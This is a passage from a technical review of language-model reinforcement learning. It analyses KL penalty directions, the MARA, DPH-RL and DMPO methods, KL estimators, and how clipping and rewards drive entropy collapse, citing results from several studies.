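The usual penalty is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the trained policy's responses. The *forward* KL divergence swaps the two distributions and averages over the reference's responses:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". These names describe what happens when the policy is too simple to match its target. If we fit a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a policy flexible enough to represent both peaks can match the target exactly, which brings both divergences to zero.

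Using forward KL as the penalty in a reward objective is a different matter, because it changes the target. The optimum becomes

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, so the correct answers in the example stay at 100 to 1 under this penalty as well.

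The forward KL penalty keeps more of the reference model's other responses. At β = 0.1, wrong answers keep a total probability of about 10%, compared with 0.2% under reverse KL. But when rewards differ, forward KL can spread probability less evenly among the good answers. If the rare answer earns 1 and the common one earns 0.9, then at β = 0.01 the rare answer is about 490 times as likely as the common one under forward KL and 220 times as likely under reverse KL. At β = 0.001, forward KL gives a much smaller ratio than reverse KL, about 5,000 compared with 10^41.

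GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the objective with a forward KL penalty is generally not the gradient of a forward KL divergence towards any fixed target. Adding the penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole objective is "mass-covering".

### Changing the reward to even out good answers

The formula for the optimum also shows which rewards would make two answers equally likely. The method that GX-Chen and colleagues build on this, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first chooses a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor z, then gives every good response the reward

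$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\,\big(\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Responses below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. In the example at β = 0.01, the rare answer receives an extra 0.046. This exactly offsets its disadvantage, so the reverse-KL optimum gives both correct answers the same probability.

The bonus can only reinforce responses that the model produces. At the start of training, the rare answer would turn up about once in 5,000 attempts, so most runs would find it only by luck. MARA also equalises the probabilities of responses rather than ideas, which brings back the problem of paraphrases. The formula also tends to give long responses a larger bonus if they pass the threshold, because every additional token lowers the probability of a text.

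In the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned the format and still produced both numbers almost equally often. In a second test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations, with another model scoring the responses. They then generated ten responses to each test prompt, counted how many were distinct in substance, and scored quality with a reward model not used in training. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Errors are standard errors.

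| Model | Held-out reward | Distinct responses | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 | 0.193 |

MARA with forward KL had the highest reward and the most distinct responses, but the table has no RLOO run with an ordinary forward KL penalty, so it doesn't separate the effect of MARA from that of the penalty. The comparison with RLOO is closer under reverse KL, and there MARA's gain in distinct responses is about one standard error. Every trained model had less semantic diversity (the average distance between the meanings of responses) than the model before training.

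For drug design, they added MARA to REINVENT, the molecule-generating method from the earlier experiments, and allowed 10,000 reward evaluations. In the main results, MARA found more high-reward molecules than REINVENT on both tasks and at both reward thresholds. On the first task at the lower threshold, it found 6,834 molecules on average, compared with REINVENT's 6,569. The gains depended on how strongly training weighted the reward. Across the three weights they tried, MARA found more molecules in 9 of 12 comparisons. On the harder task at the higher threshold, REINVENT's best setting found 1,488 molecules and MARA's best found 1,404.

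### Accounts that blame reverse KL

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say in *The Choice of Divergence* that reverse KL in theory forces a policy towards a single solution, which is the mode-seeking explanation that GX-Chen and colleagues reject. This is wrong for the penalised objective, as the example of two correct answers kept at a fixed ratio shows. But their experiments test a different question, whether a model keeps abilities it already had.

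DPH-RL first samples eight answers to each training problem from the original model. For the Llama model in the table below, problems with at least six correct answers go into a "near-perfect" set. On these problems, training ignores the reward and only penalises divergence from the saved correct answers. On the other problems, training uses the reward with no penalty. One version of the penalty uses forward KL and another uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each of two distributions with their average.

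The model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to write database queries. Bird is the benchmark that matches the training data, Spider covers other databases, and the last column averages six mathematics benchmarks. All figures are percentages. When the model gets several attempts at a problem, the problem counts as solved if any of them is correct.

| Model | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
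|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL did about equally well. DPH-RL did better on unfamiliar tasks, where the model trained with reverse KL had forgotten much more. This supports DPH-RL as a way of rehearsing old skills, but doesn't show that the direction of the divergence made the difference, because DPH-RL also changes which problems carry a penalty. The choice of problems also affected the results. When the researchers used every problem for both the reward and the Jensen-Shannon penalty, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%,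 below GRPO's.

The direction of the divergence can affect training even when it doesn't change the optimum. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) separates the choice of target from the choice of divergence used to approach it. Suppose the target is an even split between two answers and the policy has drifted to 99% and 1%. The forward KL gradient raises the rarer answer's parameter at a rate equal to the gap between target and policy, 0.49. The reverse KL gradient raises it at only 0.045, although both would eventually restore the even split. In practice the difference can be larger, because reverse KL is estimated from the policy's own samples, which seldom include the rarer answer, while saved samples from the reference still include it regularly.

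This reconciles most of DPH-RL's results with GX-Chen and colleagues' theory. DPH-RL is meant to keep the variety of the reference model, so a target that preserves that model's ratios suits it. MARA is meant to create an even spread that the reference model never had, and no penalty for leaving that model, in either direction, would do this.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame reverse KL for mode collapse, but they mean divergence from a target that depends only on reward, rather than from the reference model. Their experiments set the KL penalty to zero. They argue that ordinary policy gradients minimise reverse KL to the Boltzmann distribution in the limit as its temperature falls to zero. But at any positive temperature, this target gives equally good responses the same probability, and a flexible policy could match it. In the limit, the objective is just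 expected return, which doesn't specify how to divide probability among the best responses.

Their remedy, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of eight responses, it sets target shares proportional to exp(R/α), where α is a temperature, and penalises the squared difference between these and the policy's shares. Both methods were tested on hard puzzles, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored by comparing each solution with a standard solver's. DMPO scored 43.1% on puzzles presented as images, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, and 43.9% on the text version, compared with 40.1%. Given 16 attempts, DMPO reached 58.3% and GRPO 51.9%.

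These gains are weak evidence for the "mass-covering" explanation. The squared difference is not a forward KL divergence, and with the 99% and 1% split it would raise the rarer answer at a rate of only 0.01, more slowly than reverse KL. DMPO also calculates the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token. At the reported α of 1/15, the target for a reward gap of 0.1 is a ratio of 4.5 to 1. If two 100-token responses have shares in that ratio, their actual odds are 4.5^100 to 1, so a policy that matched the target exactly would be very narrow. DMPO searched better than GRPO, but the reason remains unclear.

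### When the code optimises something else

All these optima assume that the program follows the gradient of the objective as written. The exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from sampled ones. Shah and colleagues study two estimators, calculated at each token and added up. With r for the token's reference probability divided by its current probability, they are

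$$K1 = -\ln r, \qquad K3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

Both have the right average. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, which is why many programs use it.

A program can use either estimator in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, it subtracts the estimate as a fixed number, so the penalty lowers the reward for the sampled response. In the loss, it differentiates the estimate directly. The correct gradient includes a term from each, but most programs include only one.

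K1 works in the reward because the part that belongs in the loss averages to zero. Using K1 in the loss alone therefore adds noise but no penalty on average, whatever the value of β.

To compare the four combinations, suppose a language model chooses between two answers. The reference model gives the first answer a probability of 90%, and a single parameter controls the policy, as with the robot at the junction. The table shows how strongly each combination pushes the parameter towards the first answer at β = 1, with the task reward left out.

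| Version | Policy at 50% | Policy at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct gradient) | +0.55 | −0.035 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | +0.15 | +0.015 |
| K3 in the loss | +0.40 | −0.05 |

When the policy gives the first answer 95% probability, the penalty should push it back towards the reference model's 90%, but using K3 in the reward pushes it further away. The second answer now has half its reference probability, so K1 would reward it. K3 can't be negative, so it penalises the second answer by 0.31 and the first by almost nothing, which makes the second answer even rarer.

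Putting K3 in the loss pushes in the right direction, but Shah and colleagues show that it follows the forward KL divergence at each token. GRPO made this version popular. It also ignores how the current token affects divergence later in the response, just as an entropy term in the loss ignores later entropy. A run labelled "reverse KL" may therefore have used something close to forward KL, so comparisons between the two are hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they computed the penalty.

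To see whether this matters in practice, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Using K1 in the loss made training unstable at some values of β, and using K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every value. The other two versions trained steadily, and both did better with a smaller β.

They compared the two stable versions on two mathematics tests and three college science tests, using three seeds. K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss on every test. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6.2% in mathematics and 19.1% in science. For Llama it was 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in science, so the results don't show that the correct gradient helps most on unfamiliar subjects. The same β may also restrain the two versions by different amounts. Since a smaller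 β improved both, part of the gap may come from K3 in the loss acting as a stronger penalty. The tests measured accuracy, so they don't show which version keeps more variety.

Large training runs often learn from responses that slightly older copies of the model generated. Shah and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a number puzzle at β = 0.005. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward, or no penalty. None of these four versions of the penalty gives the correct gradient for the whole response when an older copy wrote it. Correcting the gradient would mean weighting each response by how much more or less likely the current model is to write it than the older copy was. Over hundreds of tokens, these weights vary so much that the estimate becomes very noisy.

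## Entropy changes during language-model training

When a language model learns to reason by reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a program that checks the final answer. Many recent methods use neither an entropy term nor a KL penalty. The model's entropy usually falls quickly under these methods, even though the objective doesn't explicitly include it. Researchers call a fall to near zero *entropy collapse* and worry about it because a model that keeps writing the same response to a problem can't discover a better one.

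In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) documented the fall in entropy in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and programming. They measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of each response. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test scores. By step 800, a third of the way through, the figures were 94% and 93%.

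### A curve linking entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the relation between entropy H and test score R during a run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. For example, with a = 20 and b = 60, the score is 27 at an entropy of 0.5, 38 at 0.1 and 40 at zero. The highest score on the curve is b − a, reached when entropy is zero.

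Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted performance over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. For Qwen2.5-7B, three learning algorithms gave the same curve. The formula's two constants changed smoothly with model size. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model gains performance by losing entropy and stops improving when it has none left.

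The fit doesn't establish such a trade. Entropy and test scores both change quickly at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other is likely to give a smooth curve regardless of how they are related. The exponential shape adds little evidence, because e^H departs from a straight line by at most 6% of its range when H is between 0 and 0.5.

Learning can also cause both changes. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and training raises the probability of the right one from 60% to 99%. Entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.06 because the model has improved. Entropy would fall by the same amount if the probability of the right answer dropped from 40% to 1%, but the model would have become worse.

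A better test is to change entropy by some other means and measure the effect on the score. Cui and colleagues did this with two methods described below. One kept entropy more than ten times higher than the plateau reached in ordinary training and scored better, although the original curve would predict a worse score. They report seeing no relationship between entropy and performance after intervening. They also note that researchers using other models, or data from outside the current policy, have seen different entropy patterns. The curve can therefore forecast a run that continues in the same way, but b − a isn't a limit on what a different training method could achieve.

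### Why learning often lowers entropy

A language model calculates a number z, called a logit, for every possible next token and gives each token a probability proportional to exp(z). Suppose an update changes the logits by small amounts Δz. Raising all of them equally has no effect, so the change in a token's probability depends on how its Δz compares with the average:

$$\Delta \pi(a) \approx \pi(a)\,\big(\Delta z(a) - \overline{\Delta z}\big)$$

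The average here weights each token by its probability. Differentiating the entropy formula gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \Delta\pi(a)\,\big(\ln\pi(a) + 1\big)$$

The changes in probability add up to zero, so the 1 drops out. Substituting the first equation into the second leaves a covariance:

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(\Delta z(a) - \overline{\Delta z}\big)\ln \pi(a) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi,\ \Delta z\big)$$

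Entropy therefore falls when the tokens that were already likely get the larger increases. If every prefix has its own logits, the natural policy gradient changes each logit by the step size η times the token's advantage A. The ordinary gradient also multiplies this by the token's probability. For the natural gradient,

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln \pi,\ A)$$

A model might give one answer with a probability of 80% and another with a probability of 20%. If the common answer earns a reward of 1 and the rare one earns 0, their advantages are 0.2 and −0.8, and entropy falls at a rate of 0.22η. If only the rare answer earns the reward, entropy rises at the same rate. The ordinary gradient changes entropy in the same directions, at a rate of 0.07η when the common answer is right. When only the rare answer is rewarded, entropy starts to fall once that answer's probability passes 50%.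 Entropy ends at zero in both cases.

To test this, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and rose and fell with the rate at which entropy dropped. It was larger for easy problems, where the model's most probable response is more often correct.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared predicted and observed changes in entropy between successive saved copies of their models. The formula predicted the direction of the change correctly in 42 of 44 cases, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. The check used the logit changes that training had produced, so it confirms the step from logits to entropy, which holds for any small update whatever its cause, but doesn't test whether the rewards caused those logit changes.

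### Holding back a few tokens

Cui and colleagues used the covariance to choose which tokens' updates to restrict. For each token in a batch, they subtracted the batch averages from its log-probability and advantage, then multiplied the two differences. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, this product averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

*Clip-Cov* randomly selects tokens whose product is between 1 and 5, amounting to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. *KL-Cov* selects the tokens with the highest products (0.2% of the batch for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model) and penalises the model for diverging, on those tokens, from the version that generated the responses. As in trust-region methods, this penalty slows the updates without tying the model to a fixed reference.

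These methods may restrain unlikely tokens in failed responses more than likely tokens in successful ones. A log-probability can't be above zero, so a likely token's log-probability can't be far above the average. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured an average token entropy of 0.37 for its model before training, which corresponds to an average log-probability of about −0.37. With eight responses per problem, the largest possible advantage in GRPO is about 2.65. At that entropy, the product for a likely token in a successful response stays just below 1, assuming the average advantage is near zero. The product for an unlikely token in a failed response can easily be higher. For example, it is 2.6 for a token with a probability of 5% and an advantage of −1.

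Both methods therefore probably work mainly by blocking or slowing updates that would make unlikely tokens in failed responses even less likely. Data from Yu, Li and Wu are consistent with this. Excluding one method with many tied values, the top 1% of tokens in failed responses accounted for 70–93% of those responses' positive covariance, compared with 5–13% in successful responses.

The product is also only a rough guide to what lowers entropy, because it compares tokens from different positions and problems, while the derivation compares alternative tokens at one position.

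The table gives Cui and colleagues' results as percentages. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition. "Clip-higher" is GRPO with the upper clipping limit raised from 0.2 to 0.28.

| Method | 7B average | 32B average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
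| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

KL-Cov beat GRPO on all seven benchmarks at both sizes, and Clip-Cov did so on six. The comparison uses the same data and starting models, but the paper gives a single score for each setting and no measure of variation between runs, so the two-point gain at 7B is hard to judge. The gain at 32B is much larger, although on AIME 2024 clip-higher achieved most of it by changing one number.

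Responses also became longer with the new methods than with GRPO. Longer reasoning could itself raise scores, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of higher entropy.

Another useful control is to drop the same number of tokens without considering their covariance. *Revisiting Entropy* includes a version that drops tokens at random from those with positive advantages. However, if Clip-Cov mostly drops tokens with negative advantages, comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of selecting tokens by covariance.

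### How clipping changes entropy

Clipping can lower entropy even when the reward doesn't. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses the upper and lower clipping limits separately. *Clip-high* excludes a token with a positive advantage from the update once its probability exceeds 1 + ε_high times what it was when the batch was collected. *Clip-low* excludes a token with a negative advantage once its probability falls below 1 − ε_low times what it was. Both ε values are usually 0.2.

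Clipping has the same effect as setting the advantages of the ignored tokens to zero. One can therefore put the altered advantages into the covariance formula and separate the result into three parts. For the natural gradient, leaving out a weight for how often the model reaches the prefix,

$$\Delta H \approx \eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[A\,s] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{low}}[|A|\,s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{high}}[A\,s]\Big), \qquad s = -\ln\pi - H$$

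The first part is the effect of the rewards without clipping, which equals the negative covariance from before. The second part adds back the negative updates that clip-low drops, and the third removes the positive updates that clip-high drops. Both are averages that count every other token as zero. s is positive for a token that is less likely than e^(−H). If the clipped tokens are mostly unlikely, clip-low raises entropy and clip-high lowers it.

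Language models meet this condition at most positions because one token usually has nearly all the probability. A token at 95% can never reach 1.2 times its old probability, since that would exceed 100%, but a token at 1% reaches this limit at just 1.2%. Clip-high therefore mostly stops rare tokens from becoming more common, and clip-low mostly stops them from becoming rarer.

Park and colleagues measured how concentrated the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. The larger Llama3-70B-Instruct was less concentrated before training, with one token reaching that probability at 66% of positions.

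Their theorem requires probability to be even more concentrated on one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token must have a probability of at least 98.6%. The theorem also assumes that the model has just made one update on a sample of that token. It does not cover positions where the model is undecided, which have the highest entropy, so experiments are needed to show whether the result holds in ordinary training.

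### Training on random rewards

Random rewards separate the effect of clipping from the effect of learning. If a coin toss decides whether each response earns 1 or 0, the advantage is independent of the tokens the model chose, so the first part of the formula averages to zero. The clipping parts do not average to zero, because clipping depends on how far a token's probability has moved. The formula leaves out terms in η², so random rewards could still cause a small drift through sampling noise.

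Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way, with three random seeds per setting. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy, and tightening the upper limit lowered it. With both limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, so entropy fell. Entropy rose when only the lower limit applied, so a general tendency for noise to concentrate probability can't explain the results. Entropy also fell under equal limits in Llama and OLMo models, and with rewards drawn from other distributions.

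As a further check, they gave a Qwen model random weights, which made its next-token probabilities almost uniform. Entropy then changed by less than 0.0001 during training. This fits the claim that concentrated probabilities are necessary, but it is a weak test, because a uniform distribution has maximum entropy and any small update from there barely changes it.

The strongest evidence comes from a controlled test with real rewards. Starting from saved versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Park and colleagues made one ordinary update, then made four copies of the model and the state of its optimiser, AdamW. They made the next update to each copy on the same data but with a different clipping setting: none, clip-low, clip-high or both. They repeated this for 18 combinations of saved model and batch, and compared the resulting entropies on the same text.

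Adding clip-low raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and adding clip-high lowered it by about 0.0015, whether or not the other limit was active. With both, entropy ended 0.0009 lower than with neither. These changes are tiny, but they come from a single update, and a training run makes many. Everything else was identical, so clipping must have caused the differences. The test also shows that the directions of these effects carry over to a real network, where positions share parameters.

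Entropy collapse results partly from clipping and partly from what the model learns. Park and colleagues found that removing clip-high and keeping clip-low raised entropy when rewards were random, but entropy still fell under the same setting when rewards were real.

They next trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with three runs per setting. The table gives the average over four benchmarks and the standard deviation between runs.

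| Clipping | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| No clip-low | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| No clip-high | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |

Without clip-high, the model solved more problems at least once but was no more accurate on a typical attempt. Similarly, in a search over 15 combinations of clipping limits on GSM8K, entropy was strongly associated with the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, but had no clear association with average accuracy. However, when the lower limit was 0.1, entropy rose out of control at all three upper limits tested.

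These results help to assess a surprising finding in *Spurious Rewards* by Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025). According to Park and colleagues, the paper reports that training on purely random rewards clearly improved Qwen models but improved Llama and OLMo models little or not at all. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so something else in the training must cause the improvement.

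Clipping could plausibly help one model and hurt another, because it lowers entropy and so makes a model favour the answers it already prefers. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, concentrating its probability on that answer could raise its accuracy towards 100%. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, concentrating its probability on the wrong answer could reduce its accuracy to zero.

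This explains the finding only in part, because entropy fell in all three model families but only Qwen improved. The difference would have to come from what each model already tended to write. Park and colleagues describe the improvements as a predictable consequence of the bias towards lower entropy, but their random-reward experiments measured entropy without showing that it caused the gains in accuracy. If they are right, the gains should disappear when a Qwen model trains on random rewards without clip-high.

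### Adding an entropy term

Cui and colleagues tried to prevent entropy collapse by adding an entropy term to the loss, testing four temperatures. At τ = 0.0001 and 0.001, the term had little effect on entropy. At 0.005, it held entropy steady, but the model did no better than the baselines. At 0.01, entropy rose out of control. A KL penalty towards the original model also kept entropy stable, but it lowered test scores.

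The size of a language model's vocabulary may explain why a twofold change in τ matters so much. Suppose one next token is sensible and each of 100,000 others lowers the expected reward by 0.1. The policy that balances reward against entropy gives the bad tokens a combined probability of about 0.02% at τ = 0.005 and 82% at τ = 0.01. The problem can also compound, because another bad token lowers the reward only slightly once a response is nonsense. The 0.1 is illustrative, and in practice the reduction in reward varies between positions, so no single temperature suits them all.

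One alternative is to adjust the temperature during training. *Revisiting Entropy* includes a method that does this to keep entropy above a chosen level, much as SAC does. One level it uses is the model's entropy before training, which avoids guessing a value. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a plain entropy term as a baseline, alongside Clip-Cov and KL-Cov.

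In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add an entropy term to the advantage instead of the loss. They aim to reinforce tokens at points where the model is exploring different lines of reasoning.

The effect of an entropy term in the advantage depends on how the program calculates it. Suppose the program adds the entropy of the next-token distribution to the advantage and treats this entropy as a constant when computing the gradient. The added amount is then the same whichever token the model picks, so it cancels out of the average update before clipping, as a baseline does. The term affects the average update only if it varies with the chosen token or with the success of the response, as it would if it had a cap that depended on the size of the advantage. An entropy term in the advantage therefore isn't equivalent to one in the loss, even if both use the same measure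 of entropy.

### Uncertainty about right and wrong answers

More recent work asks what kind of uncertainty a model loses. Yu, Li and Wu separate the entropy of complete responses according to whether the final answer is right:

$$H = H(\text{right or wrong}) + p\,H(\text{right responses}) + (1-p)\,H(\text{wrong responses})$$

Two models can have the same entropy but different accuracy. Suppose one model gives two correct responses, which use different methods, each half the time. Another gives one correct response and one wrong response, each half the time. Both have an entropy of 0.69 nats, but the first is always right and the second is right only half the time.

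The experiment compared six versions of GRPO for training Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Within each model size, all six used the same 8,000 problems, sampling and optimiser. The table gives the results for the 7B model. The first column is the model's score on the 500 problems in the MATH500 test, using its single most likely response to each, and the second averages this score over five tests. The last column estimates how much of the original variety of correct methods remained after training. For this estimate, a language model grouped the solutions by method, and people checked the groupings.

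| Method | MATH500 | Five tests | MATH500, 64 attempts | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 19.5% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 31.7% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 33.4% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 35.7% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 31.0% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 31.4% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

DAPO makes several changes to GRPO, including clip-higher, and EP-GRPO adjusts the advantages according to how uncertain the model is. GTPO limits the growth of entropy. Clip-Cov failed during training of a 7B-parameter model.

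Total entropy and accuracy were not consistently related at either model size. GTPO's entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet its accuracy on MATH500 was about the same as GRPO's. At 3B, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the best average score. High entropy is therefore not necessary for good accuracy on a single attempt.

The detailed rankings are less reliable because each result comes from one training run and some of the tests are small. KL-Cov's lead over DAPO in the five-test average comes from eight more correct answers on the AIME and AMC competition problems. This much noise could hide a modest relationship between entropy and accuracy.

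With GTPO, however, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was the lowest at both model sizes, falling from 94.8% to 89.6% at 7B and from 92.8% to 85.6% at 3B. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that entropy matters more for solving a problem at least once than for average accuracy.

The variety of correct ways a model finds to solve a problem is a more direct measure of what makes repeated attempts useful. At 7B, the five training methods in the table rank in the same order by this variety as by success within 64 attempts. The association was also positive at 3B. Yu, Li and Wu call this result exploratory because it rests on only five or six training methods at each size.

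They also found that failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones for every method. Hard problems could explain this, because they tend to produce both uncertainty and failure, so they compared failed and successful responses to the same 40 to 57 questions. Failed responses still had higher entropy in all 12 comparisons, and the confidence intervals excluded equality in 10. A model can therefore lose entropy by making fewer mistakes, with no change in the variety of its correct answers.

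### Reports of single runs

The Clip-Cov failure shows the risk of judging a method by its entropy. The text of *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that the 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. (The paper's results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600, but the drop is large either way.) Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

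Yu, Li and Wu suggest that Clip-Cov's failure sustained itself. When all eight responses to a problem fail, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. During the failure, most updates had no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to clip.

This happened in one run, so it doesn't show how often Clip-Cov fails or whether it caused the failure. Clip-Cov also gave the best average score at 3B, and both of Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov runs improved on GRPO. Their training also filtered out problems where all responses succeeded or all failed, since these give no difference in reward. Nobody has tested whether this filtering would have prevented the collapse.

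Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a more favourable sequence of runs, which used one or a few graphics processors to train an agent that answers questions by searching. Entropy collapsed at around step 30 in the first version and rose out of control in the next two. Clip-higher wasn't enough by itself, and in the fifth version, which used Clip-Cov, entropy settled into shrinking oscillations. The runs show what can go wrong, but they followed one project as its settings changed, so they are much weaker evidence for Clip-Cov than a comparison with repeated runs would be.
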